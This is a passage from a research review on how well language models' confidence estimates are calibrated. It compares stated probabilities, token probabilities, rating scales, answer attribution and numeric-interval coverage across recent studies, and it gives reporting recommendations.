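The three studies differ in their models, questions, prompts and scores, and in two of them the confidence estimates could belong to different answers to the same question. Kim and Kang removed most of these differences. They tested five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had 734 to 1,155 questions.

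Each model answered every question once, using the prompt from Tian and colleagues that asks for a guess and its probability. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated probability and its mark as right or wrong fixed. They then placed the answer after different texts and computed the probability the model gave the answer's tokens in each case. In the bare version, the answer follows only the question and the word "Answer:". In the other main version, it follows the confidence prompt that produced it.

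The average token probability of these same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the confidence prompt. The table gives scores averaged over the 20 combinations.

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the confidence prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

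The two token scores have almost the same ECE but err in opposite directions. After the bare question, token probabilities were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the confidence prompt, they were overconfident in all 20. Researchers could therefore judge the same model underconfident or overconfident on the same answers, depending on the text that preceded those answers.

To compare the formats, Kim and Kang subtract the ECE of the token probability from that of the stated probability. After the bare question, this gap averaged 0.304 in size. Switching to the confidence prompt moved it by an average of 0.287, so the choice of prompt mattered about as much as the difference between the formats. The 95% interval of the shift excluded zero in 19 of the 20 combinations. In 8 combinations, the switch changed which format was better calibrated, and the gap's interval excluded zero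 under both prompts.

The direction in which the gap moved depended largely on accuracy. The higher token probabilities after the confidence prompt were closer to the model's actual accuracy in 8 of the 10 combinations where it got more than half the questions right, and in none of those where it got fewer than half right. These changes nearly cancel across all 20 combinations. The average signed gap went from 0.124 to 0.126, so a paper that reported only this average would have shown almost no effect.

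The AUROC differences did not cancel out, because token probabilities ranked the answers better after the confidence prompt in every combination. The stated probabilities had a fixed average AUROC of 0.702, which was lower than the token probabilities' average after the confidence prompt but higher than their average in the other context.

### Why the ranking changes

Rescaling the token probabilities cannot raise AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757, because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. A rise that large means that the ranking changed in at least 19 of every 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

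A likely reason is that the probability of a short answer after a bare question depends partly on how likely the model is to answer briefly, which can differ from question to question. Suppose that when the model answers briefly, it gives 90% to a right answer to one question and 40% to a wrong answer to another. If it would answer the first question briefly 10% of the time and the second 50% of the time, the token probabilities are 9% and 20%, so the wrong answer ranks higher. An instruction to answer briefly restores 90% and 40%. Holtzman and colleagues described this competition between wordings.

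Kim and Kang's tests of separate parts of the prompt fit this explanation. Moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the user's text to the start of the model's reply only lowered the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.549. Adding an instruction to give nothing but a short guess raised it to 0.722, and the full confidence prompt raised it to 0.757. When the baseline was the short-guess instruction instead of the bare question, switching to the confidence prompt changed the ECE gap by only 0.113, and the intervals no longer supported any change of winner.

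Asking for a probability raised the average token probability from 0.663 to 0.732 but barely changed the ranking. Two prompts that didn't ask for confidence gave different winners on ECE in 4 of the 20 combinations, so it is not enough for a paper to say that its baseline prompt "does not ask for confidence". Kim and Kang don't attribute a fixed share of the effect to any single phrase, because the size of each edit's effect depends on the order of the edits.

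Part of the rise in token probability also comes from selection. A model that always picks its most likely next token tends to give its answer a high probability in the context that produced it. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers to the same questions using the short-guess instruction. After the bare question, the two sets had nearly equal token probabilities. After the confidence prompt, the answers produced under that prompt had token probabilities 0.187 higher. Selection does not explain the whole effect, because changing the context still moved the gap by 0.181 in ECE and 0.161 in AUROC when they repeated the comparison with the second set. For that set, token probabilities had their highest AUROC, 0.775, under the short-guess instruction that had produced the answers.

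Token probabilities can be corrected with a fitted curve that maps each probability to the accuracy observed at that level, but the curve works only in the context where it was fitted. When the researchers applied a flexible curve to the same answers in the other context, the Brier score rose by 0.12 to 0.15. That is a large increase, since curves fitted in the right context scored 0.17 to 0.20.

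### How strict marking can favour one format

Kim and Kang's usual marking rule counts an answer as correct if it matches an accepted answer or if either contains the other. They also tried exact matching, leaving out TruthfulQA because almost no answer there matches exactly. On the remaining 15 combinations, accuracy fell from 49% to 39%. After the bare question, the stricter rule moved the ECE gap by 0.181 in favour of token probabilities, but after the confidence prompt it moved the gap by only 0.005.

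An example with round numbers shows why. Suppose stated confidence averages 0.85 and token probability after the bare question averages 0.15. At 49% accuracy, they differ from accuracy by 0.36 and 0.34, which is almost a tie. If accuracy is 39% for the same answers and confidences, the differences are 0.46 and 0.24, and token probability is clearly closer. The drop in accuracy favors token probability here because its average is too low while stated confidence is too high. If token probability averages 0.73, as it does after the confidence prompt, both averages are too high and the same drop makes both differences larger by 0.10.

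Showing the options and asking for a letter made the comparison steadier. Changing the context then moved the ECE gap by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but by 0.148 on MMLU and 0.343 on SciQ for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. The format with the better AUROC never changed. A single letter leaves little room for competing wordings, and the bare version of this test already told the model to reply with only a letter.

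### How closely a stated probability follows the answer

The main experiment holds the stated probability fixed, which can make that probability seem more reliable than it is. Kim and Kang also chose the answers themselves and had the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, the model gave the standard form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. Across all four datasets, it gave the correct answer only 0.056 more than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. It gave both answers the same probability in 46% of these pairs and gave the wrong answer a higher probability in 22%.

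The models gave absurd answers, taken from other questions, an average confidence of 0.18, compared with 0.82 for correct answers. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one, and 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer. The models weren't told who had written the answers, so this difference may reflect agreement with the content rather than a preference for their own work.

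These small differences are compatible with an AUROC of 0.70 for stated probabilities. AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions, so a model can score well by giving higher numbers on easy questions, which is easier than telling a right answer from a plausible wrong one to the same question.

### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang turn their results into a checklist. The right-hand column gives the evidence for each item from their experiments.

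| What to report | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The prompt and decoding method that produced the answer | After the confidence prompt, answers produced there scored 0.187 higher than answers from another prompt |
| That the token probability and the mark belong to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead moved the ECE gap by 0.054 after the bare question and 0.224 after the confidence prompt |
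| The full text before the answer, including the markers between user and model, and where the answer starts | Changing the context moved the ECE gap by 0.287 |
| How the token probabilities are combined | Using only the first token moved the ECE gap by 0.054 to 0.060 |
| The marking rule and answer format | Exact matching moved the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question |
| A ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE | After the bare question, token probabilities won on average ECE and stated ones on average AUROC |
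| The method of estimating ECE and its bins | Other estimators moved the gap by at most 0.027 on average |
| Intervals for the gap, with a winner named only where they exclude zero | Of 13 apparent changes of winner by AUROC, the intervals supported 8 |
| The source and exact wording of any answer supplied for rating | Another accepted form of a correct answer changed stated confidence by 0.114 |

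Kim and Kang examined 15 comparisons from 12 studies and found that four did not fully state the text in which the researchers had measured the probability. Ni and colleagues read token probabilities under a prompt that also asks how certain the model is. Kim and Kang found that token probabilities rank answers well in this kind of context, so the prompt may have helped the method Ni and colleagues prefer. This explanation doesn't apply directly to Tian and colleagues, who grouped sampled answers by meaning and did not read token probabilities from the GPT or Claude models.

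No context gives a neutral token probability, so Kim and Kang advise measuring it in the context where the score will be used. A developer whose system withholds doubtful answers should measure the probability under the prompt that produces those answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the stated probability matters more for a user who sees only text.

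### African languages

In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) found that token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence in African languages, but not in English. Grimbly tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. One prompt asked the model for only the letter of the right option, and Grimbly read the letter's token probability. Another asked for the letter and the model's confidence as a percentage. In the African languages, the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English, it was 0.231 for both.

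In English, the two formats were equally well calibrated, but token probabilities were better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.68 for stated probabilities. In the African languages the figures were 0.60 and 0.55, so neither format was much help in deciding which answers to trust. Fitting a curve for each language cut the ECE of both formats to about 0.05 but did not improve the ranking.

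Grimbly scored each prompt on its own answers, and in the African languages the prompts led to the same option only 73% of the time. When the options matched, stated confidence still had the larger error, by 0.105. On AfriXNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, stated confidence had the smaller error in the matching cases, by 0.021. The difference also varied by model, from almost zero for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.286 for Llama-3.1-8B. The result is a good reason not to assume that the English comparison carries over, but it doesn't establish a general rule about African languages.

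### Reasoning before the answer

Kim and Kang's models answered at once. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which changes what the token probability of the final answer measures. If $x$ is the question, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer, the model's overall probability of giving that answer is

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r).$$

Reading the token probability after one piece of reasoning gives only $P(a\mid x,r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given question $x$ and that particular reasoning $r$. Suppose a model would reason its way to "below 105 feet" seven times in ten and to "above" three times in ten. Once the reasoning has ended with "so it must be below", the token probability of "below" is about 99%. When the reasoning ends in favor of "above", the token probability of "above" is also about 99%. A researcher would have to repeat the whole process,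 including the reasoning, many times to find the 70%.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found this effect in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct length was 2 inches. As the model's reasoning converged on 3 inches, the probability of that wrong answer rose sharply, above its level without reasoning. Across several open models and four datasets, reasoning usually improved accuracy but tended to make token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The effect was larger in a model trained to reason than in one only prompted to reason. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length alone did not cause the effect.

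Asking the model whether its answer was correct gave mixed results, but agreement among ten complete attempts remained reliable and often improved. This helps explain why agreement did so well on arithmetic in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, where each sample contained new reasoning and could reach a different answer.

The timing of a stated probability also matters. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to report confidence, distinguishes a number given before reasoning from one given after the answer. The first should estimate how often the model would solve the problem, and the second how likely this particular answer is to be right. A model that solves a problem 70% of the time could correctly report 70% beforehand and 20% after finding a flaw in its finished argument. Comparing the earlier number with a token probability read at the end would confuse the model's success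 rate on the problem with the chance that this answer is right.

### Larger and closed models

Most of the evidence on fixed answers comes from small open models that give short answers in English. Kim and Kang also tested four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and changing the context moved the gap at least as much as in the small ones. In versions of the small models not trained to follow instructions, the shift in ECE was about half as large, and the AUROC of token probabilities rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. However, the test excluded many of these models' replies because they were not in the requested format.

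Leading closed models are harder to study because few provide token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude's have never been available to outsiders and that Google withdrew access to Gemini's with Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT models were therefore the only leading family on which Hsiao could compare the two formats. The models judged summaries, and their scores were compared with expert ratings. When the quality being judged was more subjective, scores from token probabilities held up at least as well as stated confidence in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence held up better in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

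Hsiao's two methods differ in more than format. In the token method, the model gives a rating on a scale. In the stated method, it gives a true-or-false verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100, and the prompt includes a warning that it has been overconfident and an instruction to argue both sides. The result shows that a carefully designed request for stated confidence can beat a standard token method on recent models, but not which number is better for the same verdict under the same prompt. The comparison also measures agreement with expert ratings, not factual correctness.

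Other tests of recent models give mixed results for stated probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the ECE was 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 0.344 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The best of these are far below the average of 0.433 for Kim and Kang's small models, although the questions were different. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more in the version of the test without buried evidence. Its average confidence in those answers was 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Outside researchers can't check whether token probabilities would have been better calibrated on the same answers for Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they have to use repeated samples or stated probabilities.

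## Choices, scales and wording: how the question changes a stated number

To get a stated probability, researchers can ask a model to rate an answer it has chosen, judge a single statement, or divide 100% among the options. The scale may run from 0 to 100, from 0 to 20 or from 50 to 100. Some of these differences only raise or lower the numbers, which is easy to correct afterwards, but others change which answers look most reliable.

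### What each scale makes impossible

In a common design, the model picks one of two answers and rates its confidence in that choice on a half-range scale, which starts at 50%. The 50% minimum causes no problem when the model picks the answer it thinks more likely, as in the lighthouse example. But a model may answer quickly and then, when asked about its answer, rate the other one as more likely. Suppose that on ten questions it would give 80% to eight of its choices and 30% to the other two, and that these numbers are accurate, so it gets seven right. On a scale from 0 to 100%, its average confidence is 70%, the same as its accuracy. On the half-range scale, the two 30% ratings become 50% and the average rises to 74%. The model then looks overconfident, and the researcher can't see that it rates two of its own answers as probably wrong.

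In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) had models and people answer yes-or-no reasoning questions and then rate their confidence. The questions were generated for the study and unlikely to be in the models' training data. The five models, all now old, overestimated their accuracy by between 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 (GPT-3.5). People answered 66% of their questions correctly and estimated 70%. Nearly 35% of people's ratings were exactly 50%, whereas a rating between 80% and 90% was low for a model. When confidence was 10 points lower, accuracy was about 25 points lower for GPT-4o and o1, but only about 5 points lower for people. The models' ratings were badly calibrated because they were clustered near the top of the scale, but they still helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

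A researcher can also present one statement, such as "The lighthouse is under 105 feet", and ask how likely it is to be true, from 0% to 100%. The model can now report any belief, but average confidence minus average accuracy no longer measures overconfidence. Suppose half the statements are true, and a model always answers 0% or 100%. If it is wrong about 40% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones, its average report is 50%. That matches the share of true statements, so the difference is zero even though the model is overconfident.

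The usual remedy is to fold the scale, so that 30% for a statement counts as 70% confidence in its opposite. But folding can make random variation look like overconfidence. If a model has no information about the statements and outputs 40% or 60% at random, it is off by only 10 points in either direction, and these errors cancel. After folding, its confidence is always 60%, while its accuracy is 50%.

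A model that must divide 100% among all the options can't give 80% to each of two incompatible answers, and with four options its favourite must receive at least 25%. In people, this format raises confidence in the favourite, partly by ruling out incoherent reports.

A model can also be asked for a verdict instead of a number. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with an answer it had produced, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read the token probability of "True", which they called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. To improve the models' judgment, the researchers also showed them five sampled answers to the same question. Different wordings of an answer don't compete for probability under P(True), because the model judges the answer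 instead of producing it. But P(True) is still a token probability, so a model that always gives its best reply will put nearly 100% on "True" even for an answer in which it has 69% confidence.

### Options rated one at a time

When a model rates the options of a multiple-choice question separately, the ratings need not add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured these totals for six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using four-option exam questions from MMLU. The study presented each option as the answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked the model for its confidence. With P(True), the four numbers added up to about 198% when the answer appeared as the model's own and about 135% when it appeared as the user's. With percentages, the totals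 were about 315% and 243%.

These totals determine the average overconfidence across all the options. Only one option in four is right, so a total of 315% means an average rating of 79% against an average accuracy of 25%, a gap of 54 points. The gap is 9 points for a total of 135%. Dividing each rating by the total, called normalising, reduces this gap to zero however badly the model judges the options.

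For the model's favourite option, normalising can reverse the verdict. The table shows made-up ratings for two questions.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, as rated | 90% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 240% |
| Question 1, normalised | 37.5% | 25% | 20.8% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Question 2, as rated | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Question 2, normalised | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |

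If the model's top-rated answer is right on 60% of questions like the first, the original 90% is 30 points too high and the normalised 37.5% is 22.5 points too low. Normalising also changes the ranking, because answer A to question 1 originally seems more likely to be right than answer A to question 2 but seems much less likely afterwards. This may well be an improvement, since a model that gives at least 40% to each of four incompatible answers has trouble telling them apart. But a paper that normalises the ratings, as Michael and colleagues do, measures something different from a paper that reports the original ones.

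Not every model and task produces such high totals. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave four models problems with three options, exactly one of which had to be true. The correct probabilities could be calculated. When the models rated each option in a separate call, the average total was 100.3%. After normalising, the average error was 7.0 percentage points for separate calls and 7.4 for one reply covering all three options, a difference that could be due to chance. When the prompt also told the model to make the three numbers add up to 100%, the error was 8.7 points. Normalising afterwards therefore worked better on these problems than asking for the right total, although Jhang could not confirm that the top-rated option was right more often. Models may give more coherent probabilities when they can calculate them than when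 they have to judge their own knowledge of an exam question.

### Whose answer it is

In the MMLU experiment, attributing an answer to the model instead of the user raised average confidence by 16 points with P(True) and 18 points with percentages. The rise was 27 points when the model chose from seven grades between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. With percentages, confidence rose by only 1.5 points for the larger Llama but by 35 for the larger Qwen. For GPT-5.2, it rose by 8 points with P(True), 11 with percentages and 22 with verbal grades. The effect also appeared on arithmetic problems and on questions without listed options.

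One might have expected the opposite, since models often defer to what users say. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. In the multiple-choice test, however, the researchers supplied every answer, including three wrong ones per question, so the effect there comes from the label, not from any reasoning the model had done. Besides the label, the prompts also differed slightly in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Kim and Kang's models, by contrast, were slightly more confident in their own wrong answers without being told who wrote them.

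Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the format, and also improved the Brier score. But almost any change that lowers the stated confidence of a much too confident model will improve both scores. Some wrong answers received a confidence near 0% when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own, which is better evidence that the method helps. If labeling answers as the model's own raises confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones, removing that label should also make confidence better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC would measure.

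### Scales, rounding and probability words

Models use very little of a 101-point scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on exam questions, arithmetic problems and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Rounding alone cannot produce such overconfidence, because rounding to the nearest five moves a number by at most 2.5 points. Rounding does lose information about how answers rank by confidence, because answers given the same number are tied.

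To compare scales, Dai and Wang use a measure from psychology called meta-d′. Let $H$ be the share of right answers with confidence above some cut-off, and $F$ the share of wrong answers above it. Then

$$\text{meta-}d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. If confidence says nothing about correctness, $H$ equals $F$ and the measure is zero. Dai and Wang divide it by a matching measure of performance on the task, so that 1 is the ideal. A scale from 0 to 20 gave the best ratio for all six models and for a smaller one they added. The ratio was 0.95 instead of 0.92 for GPT-5.2, and 0.89 instead of 0.82 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 gave the lowest meta-d′ for every model.

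The advantage of the 0–20 scale is odd because its 21 values correspond exactly to the multiples of five, which already made up 89% to 97% of the reports on the 0–100 scale. If models were only rounding to the nearest five, changing the scale would make no difference. They may have learned habits for writing "95" and "100" that they don't have for "19" and "20".

The small differences also deserve some caution, because Dai and Wang's accuracy figures for Gemini are hard to reconcile with its reported AUROC. Its accuracy was 78% overall and 79% where it wrote 100, so its most common report hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. That would put its AUROC below 0.6, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. They average over three datasets, which may explain part of the gap.

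Raising the bottom of the scale had a larger effect. In Dai and Wang's prompts, the lowest number always means "no confidence", so a model halfway between no confidence and certainty should write 80 on a scale from 60 to 100. The models did not adapt this way. The ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. The middle 90% of Qwen's reports covered only 3.1% of the range, little more than one point. A floor of 20 made no significant difference. These scales differ from the half-range scale, on which 50 means an even chance, but the results suggest that a high floor will bunch a model's reports near the top of the scale.

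Unfamiliar units can also make answers less accurate. In problems that require Bayes's rule, Jhang replaced the 0–100 scale with scales ending at 13 or 15, and the average error rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. When the problems were stated in percentages, 31% of responses on the 0–100 scale repeated a percentage from the text, compared with under 2% on the smaller scales, but less copying did not make the answers more accurate. A shorter scale probably helps only if its units are easy to convert.

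Confidence stated in words such as "unlikely" must also be converted to a number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven probability expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but tended to give them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The upward shift seemed slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the evidence for this was weak. The models also turned numbers into words and, in separate queries, turned those words back into numbers. Most came reasonably close to the original numbers, but a few did no better than chance. Researchers who collect confidence in words should therefore measure how the particular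 model uses them before calculating its ECE.

### Rewording the instruction

Small changes in wording had little effect on stated confidence in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026). The study tested eleven models on four sets of factual questions, using ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". It compared only answers with the same meaning. The standard deviation of stated confidence across the versions averaged about 0.01 on SciQ and 0.02 on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. For token probabilities, it was 0.05 to 0.06.

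This is consistent with Kim and Kang's finding that the text before an answer can change its token probability fivefold. Much of the difference in their experiments came from the request for a brief answer, which all ten of Xia's versions include. Xia and colleagues also varied the instruction to answer, not the question about confidence, so their result does not cover changes such as replacing "your answer" with "the answer".

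Stated confidence is stable, but it seems to depend mostly on the question and only slightly on the answer. When the models gave answers with different meanings to the same question, their stated confidence differed by only about 0.03 more on SciQ, and 0.07 more on PopQA, than it did between rewordings of one answer. For P(True), these gaps were 0.18 and 0.25. P(True) also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.73 on SciQ and 0.80 on PopQA, compared with 0.64 and 0.66 for stated confidence.

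Xia and colleagues use a simulation to show how well such a number can score. Suppose questions vary evenly in difficulty, so that the chance $p$ of a right answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the confidence is always exactly $p$, whatever the answer. Calibration is then perfect. Right answers come from a question with density $2p$ and wrong ones from a question with density $2(1-p)$, so

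$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 2p\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^2\bigr)\,dp=\tfrac56\approx0.83.$$

Yet the number is useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

### Several estimates instead of one

If models write 95 or 100 by default, asking for several probabilities might change that. Two studies by the same author test this. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked for five estimates of the probability that a statement is true, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. The statements describe everyday scenes, and a new sentence makes each one more or less likely. If the ground is wet and people carry umbrellas, for example, it has probably rained, but news of a nearby water festival should lower that probability.

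Averaging five estimates instead of using one reduced the share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95% from 30% to 4% for Qwen3-8B, from 42% to 5% for OLMo-2-7B, and from 25% to 14% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. But the averages also shifted less in response to the new sentence. The mean shift in the correct direction dropped from 18.6 to 10.7 points for Qwen, from 20.0 to 6.3 for OLMo, and only from 25.3 to 22.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

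In the two small models, the prompt pulled the numbers towards the middle and also made them less likely to shift in the correct direction. If we count no change as half, as AUROC does with ties, the share of shifts in the correct direction fell from 76% to 68% for Qwen and from 69% to 59% for OLMo. For GPT-6.1 Sol it rose slightly, from 87% to 89%. Averaging is only part of the reason, since the shift in Qwen's highest-weighted estimate alone was still 4.6 points smaller than with a single estimate.

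The scenes have no correct probability, so this experiment cannot show whether the less extreme numbers were better calibrated. Jhang's later experiments do have correct probabilities. On problems that require Bayes's rule, the average error of four models was 5.1 points for a single estimate, 7.8 for several estimates without weights and 10.5 for several with weights. Ignoring the weights in those last answers changed the error by only 0.05 points, so the extra error came from asking for weights, not from using them. When the models wrote a short calculation before giving a single estimate, the error fell to 0.8 points.

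On problems that give two groups' success or failure rates and ask for the combined success rate, several weighted estimates had an error of 2.1 points, compared with 7.9 for a single estimate. Most of that gain came from one model, Gemma 4 26B, and the short calculation removed the error entirely. The prompts that improved calibration for Tian and colleagues asked for several different answers, so the model had to name alternatives to its top answer. The prompts here asked for five probabilities for one answer, which doesn't bring in any alternatives.

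### What a correction can repair

With enough answers marked right or wrong, a researcher can fit a correction curve to stated probabilities, just as with token probabilities. The curve can lower every 95% to 85%, or spread out ratings that cluster between 80% and 100%. If the curve always rises, it doesn't change how the answers rank, so it can't separate answers given the same number or undo changes in ranking caused by how the question was asked.

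| Change to the question | Effect on the ranking | What a fitted curve can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings squeezed into the top of the scale | None, if the model still writes different numbers | Stretch them again |
| Floor of 50% | Ties all the beliefs below 50% | Correct their average, not separate them |
| Rounding | Ties answers with similar confidence | Correct the level of each number |
| Normalising over the options | Can reorder answers to different questions | Correct the level, if fitted after normalising |
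| Answer labelled as the model's own | Probably some | Correct each label with its own curve |
| Scale of 60–100 instead of 0–100 | Worse separation of right and wrong answers | Correct the level only |
| Several weighted estimates | Worse in two small models, slightly better in a recent large one | Correct the level only |

Comparing ECE before fitting a recalibration curve can favour a format only because its average stated confidence is lower, even though a curve could lower the other format's average too. A fairer way to choose between formats is to fit a separate curve for each on one set of questions and compare Brier scores on another. Having the model rate several answers to the same question would also show whether it is judging the answers or only the difficulty of the question.

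## Numeric intervals that models produce

When a model is asked for an interval, the questioner sets the confidence level, so the model can't default to writing "95" and has to express its uncertainty through the interval's width. Four studies have measured coverage on very different kinds of questions. In all four, average coverage at the 90% and 95% levels was between 10 and 89 percentage points below the requested level.

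### How often the intervals contain the truth

The oldest results come from *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on questions with numeric answers from FinQA (financial questions), a medical collection and MMLU. The prompt asked for a lower and an upper bound and specified how sure the model should be, from 60% to 95%, that the answer lay between them. At the 95% level, GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer for 21% of the financial questions, 60% of the medical questions and 67% of the MMLU questions. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 6%, 48% and 59%.

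In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They computed the true values from raw data on personality, health and jobs, and chose statistics that don't appear word for word in published sources. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

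Models did better on Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting questions, which concern numbers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a 90% interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the outcome 79.1% of the time, Grok 4's 76.4% and GPT-5.4's 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest rate of the eleven models, at 61.5%.

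Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3. Each model worked as a data analyst and received a story about, say, irrigation and soil erosion, along with a table of data and a computer for running code. In some tasks, it had to estimate the average effect of one variable on another and give a 95% interval. Leban and colleagues generated the data from their own equations, so they knew the true effect. The intervals contained it 39% of the time across the twelve models and 46% of the time for GPT-6 Astra. About three quarters of the misses were intervals centred near the true effect but too narrow. Because the models calculated these intervals from data, the result is weak evidence of how well they judge their own memory.

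The studies use different levels, so it helps to convert each result into the factor by which the intervals would have to widen. If the errors are normally distributed around the centre of the interval, then for a requested level $L$ and actual coverage $C$ this factor is

$$k=\frac{\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+L}{2}\right)}{\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+C}{2}\right)}.$$

| Result | Level | Coverage | Widening needed |
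|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko, best model | 90% | 79% | 1.3 times |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, weakest model | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 times |
| Bahaj and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini on MMLU | 95% | 67% | 2.0 times |
| Bahaj and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini on financial questions | 95% | 21% | 7 times |
| Leban and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% | 3.2 times |
| Hobor and colleagues, highest coverage | 95% | 44% | 3.4 times |
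| Hobor and colleagues, lowest coverage | 95% | 9% | 17 times |

The factor is 2.4 for people whose 90% intervals contain the truth half the time. The forecasting models were less overprecise than these people, and all the models asked about population statistics were more overprecise. Real errors rarely follow a normal distribution, so the larger factors are only rough estimates.

### Why the shortfalls differ so much

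An interval can contain the true value because it is wide or because its centre is close to that value. Stronger models have an advantage because their centres tend to be closer, even if they are no better at judging their own uncertainty. In the study of population statistics, the median error was about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If both models had given intervals extending 30% of the true value to either side, Opus's would have contained the true value more than half the time and Haiku's much less than half. The intervals they actually gave contained it 42.6% of the time for Opus and 9.5% for Haiku.

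But capability can't explain the difference between the studies, because some models were tested in more than one. Claude Opus 4.5's 90% intervals for the forecasting questions contained the true value 65% to 73% of the time, depending on its reasoning setting. By the formula above, those intervals needed to be 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide to reach 90% coverage, while its intervals for population statistics needed to be about 3.5 times as wide.

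Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. A forecaster can often start from last year's figure and its usual variation, but someone estimating an unpublished statistic may have no such starting point. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Widening the intervals modestly won't help much when estimates are this far off in one direction. In the data-analysis tasks, coverage was 79% when the models had clean data and 29% when the measurements were severely distorted.

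Retrieval also generally improved coverage on the forecasting questions, first when the models received background information and again when they could search for news. The gains were largest for open models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. But when Hobor and colleagues let models search the web, the median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. The exact statistics were unpublished, so the searches may have turned up related figures that were worse than the models' own estimates. Coverage of the forecasts also fell from about 86% after one round of searching to 65% after five, but this is probably because models search longer when the question is hard. The number of searches is therefore a poor measure of whether retrieval helps.

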